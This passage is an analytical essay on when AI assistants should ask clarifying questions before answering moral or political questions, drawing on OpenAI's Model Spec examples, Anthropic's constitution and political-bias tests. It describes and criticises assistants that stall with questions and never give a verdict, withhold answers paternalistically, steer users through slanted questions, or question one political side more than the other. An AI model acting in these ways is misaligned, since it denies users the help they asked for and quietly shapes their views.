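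Applying these results to value questions requires a further inference. Someone who asks "Who was the president?" has a particular year in mind, even if they don't mention it. Someone who asks whether it's wrong to lie to a friend may have no particular lie in mind and could be asking about lying in general. A model that never asks clarifying questions would serve this person well. But if the person feels guilty about a lie they told, the model would serve them well only if its answer covered that kind of lie.

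### Measuring the cost to users

The burden of answering a question is harder to estimate than the question's value, partly because it varies so much. A one-word reply takes a few seconds on a keyboard, but explaining a quarrel takes much longer, especially on a phone or in a second language. Explaining it may also be painful for a user who is upset, though another user may be glad to be asked.

A company with millions of users could measure some of this. It could randomly assign people who ask abstract value questions to get a clarifying question first, a conditional answer, or a conditional answer followed by a clarifying question. It could then record how many reply, how long they take, and how useful they find the final answer a day later. The company would have to follow up the users who left as well as those who stayed, because surveying only those who stayed would select the people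 who minded the question least.

Departures are also hard to interpret, because a user who leaves after a conditional answer may have got what they wanted, while one who leaves after a bare question has received no answer. Message counts can mislead too, because clarifying questions lengthen conversations whether or not they improve the answer. A company that judged its assistant by conversation length would have a reason to make it ask too many questions.

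### Private facts and other people's secrets

The facts that decide a moral question are often private, such as an affair, an illness or a debt. An honest reply to "What was the lie about?" could reveal something the user has told nobody else. Even a small risk of exposure can outweigh the benefit of asking. On the scores used above, a 1% chance of a 200-point harm lowers the expected value of asking by 2 points, which cancels its whole advantage over a conditional answer.

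The user's reply may also reveal someone else's secrets. If a user lied to conceal a friend's diagnosis from the friend's employer, explaining the lie means disclosing the diagnosis. The friend hasn't agreed to this and probably won't find out. A user deciding whether to reply may think only of their own embarrassment, so the assistant should treat the friend's privacy as a separate reason not to ask.

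Asking a question can have drawbacks beyond the conversation if the assistant remembers the answer. OpenAI's October 2026 guidance includes a principle of "contextual integrity", which, as Cornelißen explains, means that information suitable for a private reply may be out of place in an email or a document. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, describes OpenAI's example of a user who has told ChatGPT about a pregnancy and later asks it to write to colleagues about changing restaurants. The message must not mention the pregnancy. Similarly, if a user describes lying to a friend and later asks for help with that friend's birthday card, the card should not mention the lie.

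Cornelißen points out that this is intended behaviour and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document. He advises teams to decide for themselves what belongs in an assistant's memory and to keep other people's personal data out of it, which is hard to do when the assistant has just asked the user what a friend did.

Memory can also spare the user a question, as with the San Francisco Giants supporter. But a model should take more care with remembered facts about someone's private life than with their favourite team. If a user once described a quarrel with a friend called Anna and now asks whether lying to friends is wrong, "Is this about Anna?" could be unsettling, and the guess could be wrong. As Cornelißen describes the new guidance, a model should weigh the benefit of using remembered information against the risks that it is out of date, misunderstood or unsuitable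 for the audience. A general answer that covers Anna's case without mentioning her would often be enough.

When the assistant needs to ask a question, it can limit how much personal information the user has to reveal. The user can answer "Could your friend still do anything about it if they knew?" with a yes or no, and that may be enough to reach a verdict without revealing what the lie was. Similarly, the assistant in Park and colleagues' model asks about individual preferences partly because a traveller may not want to disclose their exact finances. For the tax question, the assistant can ask which country the user means without asking what they earn. If the user wants to know how a proposal would affect them, the assistant can give the income thresholds and let them work out where they fall.

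Narrow questions don't fully protect privacy, because an assistant can infer more from the replies than the user meant to reveal. In Park and colleagues' model, the purpose of asking about one preference is to infer the others. A few harmless-looking replies about which attractions someone would skip could reveal that they are short of money. Similarly, if a user says that the friend is in hospital, that the lie was about test results and that the family agreed to it, the user has more or less disclosed that the friend is seriously ill.

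## Whether asking respects the user, steers the user or avoids the question

A question can annoy a user even if it takes seconds to answer and reveals nothing private. Suppose someone asks whether it's wrong to lie to a friend, and the assistant replies, "What was the lie about?" One user may feel listened to, another interrogated, and a third may suspect that the assistant is stalling. Any of them could be right, depending on why the assistant asked and how it uses the answer.

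Asking is respectful if the details of the user's life matter to the answer and the assistant asks in order to take them into account. A thoughtful friend would probably ask too. Someone agonizing over a lie then gets advice about that lie instead of a general rule they already know.

Asking is paternalistic if the assistant assumes that the user can't want a general answer, or withholds its answer until they explain themselves. For example, someone might ask about the ethics of honesty out of curiosity. An assistant that decides they must be hiding something, and that talking about it would do them good, is managing them for their own supposed benefit. Asking isn't paternalistic by itself, because the user can ignore the question and still get an answer.

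An assistant that asks for facts is evading the question if it wouldn't answer whatever the user replied. Suppose a user asks whether a lie was right, and the assistant asks, "What was the lie about?" The user explains that it kept a surprise party secret, and the assistant responds, "Only you can decide whether that was right." The user has made the effort to explain and is no better off. The evasion is hard to spot from the assistant's first message, because its question looks like the start of an answer.

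An assistant can decline to give a verdict without being evasive. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec includes an example in which a user asks whether to buy shares in a company called Acme. OpenAI rejected a reply that refused to advise and listed things to consider, such as the user's goals and tolerance for risk. The reply it accepted also gave no verdict on Acme, but told the user that broad index funds suit most people better than individual shares and offered to look up analysts' reports. The user could act on that advice without answering any questions.

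### Do OpenAI's 2025 examples fit together?

OpenAI has since replaced that version, but its examples show in unusual detail when the company wanted an assistant to answer, ask or hold back.

| What the user asks | What OpenAI wanted |
|---|---|
| Should euthanasia be legal? | Laws, social norms and cultural perspectives, with no stance |
| Do you believe in affirmative action? | An offer of different perspectives and "Why do you ask?", or a summary of both sides and a question about the user's view |
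| Should I break up with him? (The user isn't sure they still like him.) | No verdict, and a question about what was happening when their feelings changed |
| Should tall people be allowed to play sports? | A plain yes |
| Should slavery be legal? | A clear statement that slavery is wrong |
| Should I be nice to my friend? (The user demands a yes or no.) | Yes |

In most of these examples, the assistant answers plainly when there is no serious disagreement, surveys views when the public is divided, and leaves personal decisions to the person who has to live with them. Treating an easy question as a hard one is also evasion. For the question about tall people, OpenAI marked a reply beginning "This is a complex question" as a violation.

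The lie question only partly fits the pattern. OpenAI's general rule for moral questions was to give context without taking a stance, which suggests that the assistant should survey different views. But the company accepted the assistant telling someone to be nice to a friend, and "lying to a friend is usually wrong" is hardly more controversial. The lie question seems closer to that example, so a general answer with its main exceptions would probably have been acceptable.

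Someone also has to decide which questions are settled. An assistant that surveyed views whenever the public disagreed would have done so on slavery, which many people once defended. OpenAI avoided this by making an exception for fundamental human rights violations. The exception is a good one, but the company had to make a moral judgment to decide where its assistant should stop being neutral.

In the break-up example, the assistant could withhold a verdict because it knows almost nothing about the relationship or because the decision belongs to the user. OpenAI seems to have relied mainly on the second reason, since it criticized the reply "Honestly? Yes" for answering the question on the user's behalf. Both reasons support asking a question at first, but they lead to different behaviour once the user replies. An assistant that held back for lack of facts should give its opinion after hearing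 them, whereas one that held back to respect the user's autonomy should never give one, however much the user tells it.

The first reason seems better. An opinion doesn't take a decision away from anyone, and people often ask friends for opinions about their relationships. If the user's situation is like that of the woman whose partner was tracking her location, the assistant can say that the user has good reason to leave, and the user will still decide whether to do so.

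"Why do you ask?" is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidance, in which OpenAI told the assistant not to ask about a user's intentions merely to decide whether to refuse. That instruction is sensible because people with bad intentions can lie about them and honest users may feel accused. Accepting the question is consistent with the instruction as long as the assistant would discuss affirmative action whatever the user replied. But the user can't tell from the question whether the assistant is tailoring its answer or screening them. The other accepted reply avoids this problem by summarizing both sides before asking anything.

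OpenAI let users override much of this. Its advice on clarifying questions was a "guideline", which even an implicit cue could override, so an impatient "just tell me" should have been enough to stop the questions. Neutrality was a stronger default that only an explicit instruction could change. If a user wrote "Taxes are bad. Change my mind," the assistant was supposed to argue for taxes, and OpenAI rejected a reply in which the assistant said it wasn't there to convince anyone. Users could therefore get an argument for one side by asking for it directly, but asking what the assistant thought was more likely to get them a survey of views.

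### The October 2026 version

The current Model Spec addresses paternalism more directly. As Mowshowitz quotes it, OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency by "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". It also criticizes the opposite failure of following instructions only literally or aiming for immediate approval.

OpenAI's solution is for the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. For example, if a user might regret sending an angry email, the model can point this out and help them reflect. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of their decision as a decision they have already made.

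On the lie question, then, an assistant may suspect that the user has a particular lie in mind, but it shouldn't act as if they had said so. It can answer the general question, mention the facts that would make an exception, and let the user bring up their own case. Cornelißen reports two related rules: the model should distinguish what a user has said from what it has inferred, and preferences it infers from context must never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level of authority. So if a user writes "I'm asking in general", the assistant should believe them, even if they described a quarrel with a friend last week.

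The new version of the Model Spec doesn't rule out asking. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), two of its five core values are care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, and human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care is a reason to learn about the friend, and agency is a reason to leave the user in charge of the conversation. An optional question at the end of an answer is compatible with both.

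Objectivity remains a default on political questions. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but Newsroom America reports that the model shouldn't assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, also writes that the model can take a side when asked. So the model should give a balanced reply when someone asks whether taxes on the wealthy should rise, and make the case for higher taxes if the person requests it. "What do you think?" is less clear, because it could be a request for the assistant's opinion or just a polite way of asking for information.

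It is unclear how much the new examples will guide models. Mowshowitz complains that many of them have overdetermined answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. Some older examples have the same problem, such as the question about tall people, which no assistant should need help answering. A more useful example would show a user describing a lie in detail and asking whether it was wrong, with reasonable arguments on both sides.

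OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company doesn't want to judge what is moral through its choice of which instructions its models obey. That is a good reason to help people whose views OpenAI dislikes, but a weaker reason to withhold a moral opinion from someone who has asked for one.

### Anthropic's approach

Anthropic's constitution for Claude contains a similar warning against treating users as fragile. Anthropic wants Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them, rather than help in a "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt way". An intelligent adult who asks a general question has presumably chosen to keep it general, which favours a general answer. But they can also cope with being asked what happened, and can decline to say.

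Anthropic prefers to cultivate good judgment in Claude instead of relying mostly on strict rules, partly because it thinks training Claude to follow a rule can affect how Claude sees itself. For example, if Claude learned to always recommend professional help when someone discusses an emotional topic, even when this didn't help the person, it might come to see itself as something that cares more about "covering myself" than about the person's needs. This hypothesis applies equally to a rule that Claude must always ask for context before answering a moral question. A model trained that way could learn that the purpose of asking is to avoid blame for the answer.

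However, Anthropic acknowledges that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify. That matters more in politics than in private life. If Claude uses its judgment about whether to ask someone about a lie, the worst likely outcome is an unnecessary question, but outsiders can't easily tell good judgment from bias when it decides which voters must explain themselves.

Under the constitution, Claude should by default give balanced information on contested political topics and not volunteer its own opinions, much as people expect of professionals who serve the public. A doctor may have strong views about taxes and not share them with patients. If a patient asked, though, the doctor would normally say "I'd rather not get into that", and wouldn't ask a series of questions to avoid saying it. Open reticence isn't evasion, because the user knows at once that they will have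 to look elsewhere for a verdict.

### Should a chatbot answer at all?

In *The questions ChatGPT shouldn't answer* (2025), a critique of an earlier version of the Model Spec, Verge journalist Elizabeth Lopatto objects to chatbots answering ethical questions at all. One reason to agree is that people learn to judge by working through moral problems themselves, and they may get less practice if a machine gives them every verdict.

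Asking for facts first doesn't answer this objection, because the assistant still gives a verdict afterwards. It may even strengthen the objection, since a verdict tailored to the user's own life is harder to ignore than a general principle. An assistant that asked questions only to help the user think, and told them so, would come closer to answering it. That approach would suit a student who wants to practise moral reasoning, but it would irritate somebody who has to decide tonight whether to confess.

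The objection is stronger when an assistant gives a verdict than when it surveys different views. A chatbot can set out the arguments about euthanasia without doing the user's thinking for them, just as a library book can. OpenAI argued in 2025 that refusing to discuss a polarizing topic is itself a kind of agenda, because it implicitly endorses the status quo. This is a good argument for discussing taxes, but it doesn't show that the assistant should say whether they ought to rise.

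### How librarians ask

Librarians have to find out what people need without prying. Someone who asks for books on divorce law might be a law student or a novelist, or might be about to leave their spouse and not want to say so at a public desk.

In *Neutral Questioning* (1986), Brenda Dervin and Patricia Dewdney advised librarians to ask about the situation behind a question and what the person hopes to do with the answer, but to avoid asking "why". "Why do you want to know?" can sound like a demand for justification, whereas "How would you like to use this?" assumes the person is entitled to the information and lets them decide how much to reveal. The person leaving their spouse can say "I need to know how long it takes" without explaining further.

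An assistant could change its questions in the same way:

| Instead of | The assistant could ask |
|---|---|
| "Why do you ask?" | "What would you like the answer to help you with?" |
| "What did you lie about?" | "Is there a situation you'd like me to consider, or are you asking in general?" |
| "Why do you want to tax the wealthy more?" | "Would you like the main arguments, the evidence on a particular proposal, or both?" |

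The second row matters most for abstract value questions. "What did you lie about?" presumes that the user has lied, while the neutral version is equally easy for the student and the guilty friend to answer. In the third row, the assistant avoids asking for the user's political opinion, which it doesn't need and which might make its answer sycophantic.

Neutral wording may work less well for a chatbot than for a librarian. A librarian mostly needs to find the right material, but an assistant may be about to judge the user's conduct, so even a gently worded question can feel accusatory. A developer could test this by randomly assigning people who ask the same moral question to get either "Why do you ask?" or a neutral equivalent, then comparing how many reply and how many say they felt judged. The test should also include a group that gets an answer straight away, since even a gently worded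 question may be unnecessary.

### Questions that favour a moral view

Even a tactful question can steer the user. In 2025, OpenAI forbade the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and counted selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as steering. An assistant can also steer without an agenda, by asking about some facts and not others.

Suppose the assistant responds to the question about lying by asking, "Was anyone hurt?" This suggests that consequences decide the matter. "Had you promised to be honest with her?" suggests that a duty does, and "Would she have agreed to it if you'd asked?" suggests that consent does. A follower of Kant thinks that none of these facts could make the lie right. A user with no settled view may accept the suggestion about what matters without noticing that the assistant has made a moral choice for them.

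The tax question has the same problem. Asking "How much would it raise?" treats the tax as a way to pay for things, asking "How did they get their money?" treats it as a matter of what people deserve, and asking "How wide is the wealth gap?" assumes that the gap matters. An assistant that asks only about revenue leaves out people who think the state has no right to the money and people who would tax large fortunes even if the tax raised nothing.

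A method for choosing questions automatically can build in this kind of bias. ClarifyDelphi's rewards, for example, depended on Delphi's verdicts. If a model used in this way gave no weight to consent, questions about consent would earn no reward, the system would learn not to ask them, and users would never see that consideration. A direct answer from the same model would at least show users the flawed verdict, which they could then dispute.

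Developers can steer users too. OpenAI's 2025 guidance let a developer instruct the assistant to oppose affirmative action, and the assistant was then supposed to reply with a firm "No" instead of "Why do you ask?" OpenAI conceded that the user might not know about the instruction. An instruction to ask slanted questions would be even harder for the user to detect, because the assistant would never state the opinion behind them.

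An assistant can't be completely neutral in what it asks, because it can't ask about everything. But it can make its choices visible by saying why a fact matters and to whom, as in "Some people would excuse the lie if it spared her pain. Did it?" It can also start with an open question, such as "What seems most important to you about it?", though this works less well for users who came because they don't know what matters. A conditional answer has the advantage of showing several considerations at once, which lets the user see which ones the assistant left out.

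### Questioning one side more than the other

An assistant could also ask good questions but ask them mostly of users on one side of an issue. Suppose one user asks whether taxes on the wealthy should rise and gets a summary of the arguments, while another asks whether they should fall and gets "Which taxes do you mean, and what would you cut to pay for it?" Each reply is defensible alone, but together they mean that the second user has to defend a position before getting what the first user got immediately.

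Small differences in treatment add up, even if someone reading any one conversation would see nothing wrong. Suppose 1,000 people ask each version of a question, and the assistant asks 10% of the first group and 40% of the second for facts before answering. If one in five of the people it asks leaves without replying, 20 people in the first group and 80 in the second never get an answer.

OpenAI's 2025 rules on fairness would seem to forbid asking only one side for details, because they required the same reasoning and standards in similar situations. OpenAI's example was a mathematical proof that should get the same score whether the student is called Mike or Maria. But it is hard to find equally clear political questions to compare. If one side's question names a specific bill and the other's doesn't, it may be fair to ask only the second person for details.

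The two companies' 2025 tests of political bias would differ in how well they caught an assistant that asked one political side more clarifying questions than the other. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* used about 500 prompts, five with different political slants on each of 100 topics. A model graded each reply for several kinds of bias, including one-sided coverage and unjustified refusals. A clarifying question states no opinion, favours neither side openly and isn't quite a refusal, so it could easily get a good score. Comparing the scores for liberal and conservative prompts would reveal the unequal questioning only if the grader marked replies down for asking.

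Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* used 1,350 pairs of prompts that asked for similar help from opposing political perspectives. Its grader compared the two replies in each pair, so it would probably detect if one user got an essay and the other got a question. But the test stopped after one reply and couldn't show whether the assistant went on to help the user it had questioned, or whether it asked one side which country they meant and the other for a justification. In Stray and colleagues' study of balanced replies, participants rated complete replies, so the study didn't test how they would feel about being questioned first.

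The number of prompts also matters. Suppose an assistant asks clarifying questions in response to 10% of liberal prompts and 15% of conservative ones. With 100 prompts on each side, the standard error of the difference is about 4.7 percentage points, so the 5-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 1,350 on each side, the standard error is about 1.3 points and the gap would be clear. A developer could therefore use a large set of paired prompts to look for unequal questioning. The developer would need to count clarifying questions separately from refusals, compare what the assistant asks for, and have simulated users reply to see what the assistant does next.

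### Four checks

A developer, or a sceptical user, can check a clarifying question in four ways:

1. **Would any reply change the answer?** Write down two or three plausible replies and draft the answer to each. If the drafts are the same, there is no reason to ask. "Could your friend still act on the truth?" passes this check for the lie question, while "How do you feel about lying?" probably fails it.
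2. **Will the assistant then answer?** Give it one of those replies and see what it does. If it responds with another question or "only you can decide", the first question was evasive. If it never intended to give a verdict, as may be the case with taxes, it should say so before asking anything.
3. **Can the user decline and still get an answer?** Reply "I'd rather not say" or "I'm asking in general". The assistant should then give the best general or conditional answer it can, with no hint that the user has been uncooperative.
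4. **Does it treat political sides alike?** Ask equally vague questions from opposing sides many times, and compare how often the assistant asks for details, what it asks about, and how many messages each side needs to get an answer.

The first two checks catch most evasion, and the third catches most paternalism. But a question like "Was anyone hurt?" can pass all three and still steer the user, because it could change the answer, lead to a verdict and be optional. The fourth check can reveal steering between political parties, but not a habit of treating private moral questions as if only consequences mattered. To find that habit, a developer would have to collect the questions the assistant asks about many different lies and ask people with different moral views what those questions leave out.

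If a user asks about affirmative action, their reply to "Why do you ask?" would change little in the answer, because the arguments are much the same whatever they say. The question is more useful when the user's purpose would change the form of the answer, for instance if a student needs an essay plan and a voter needs a summary of a ballot measure. Even then, the assistant could begin with a short summary and ask whether the user would like an essay plan or a summary of the measure.
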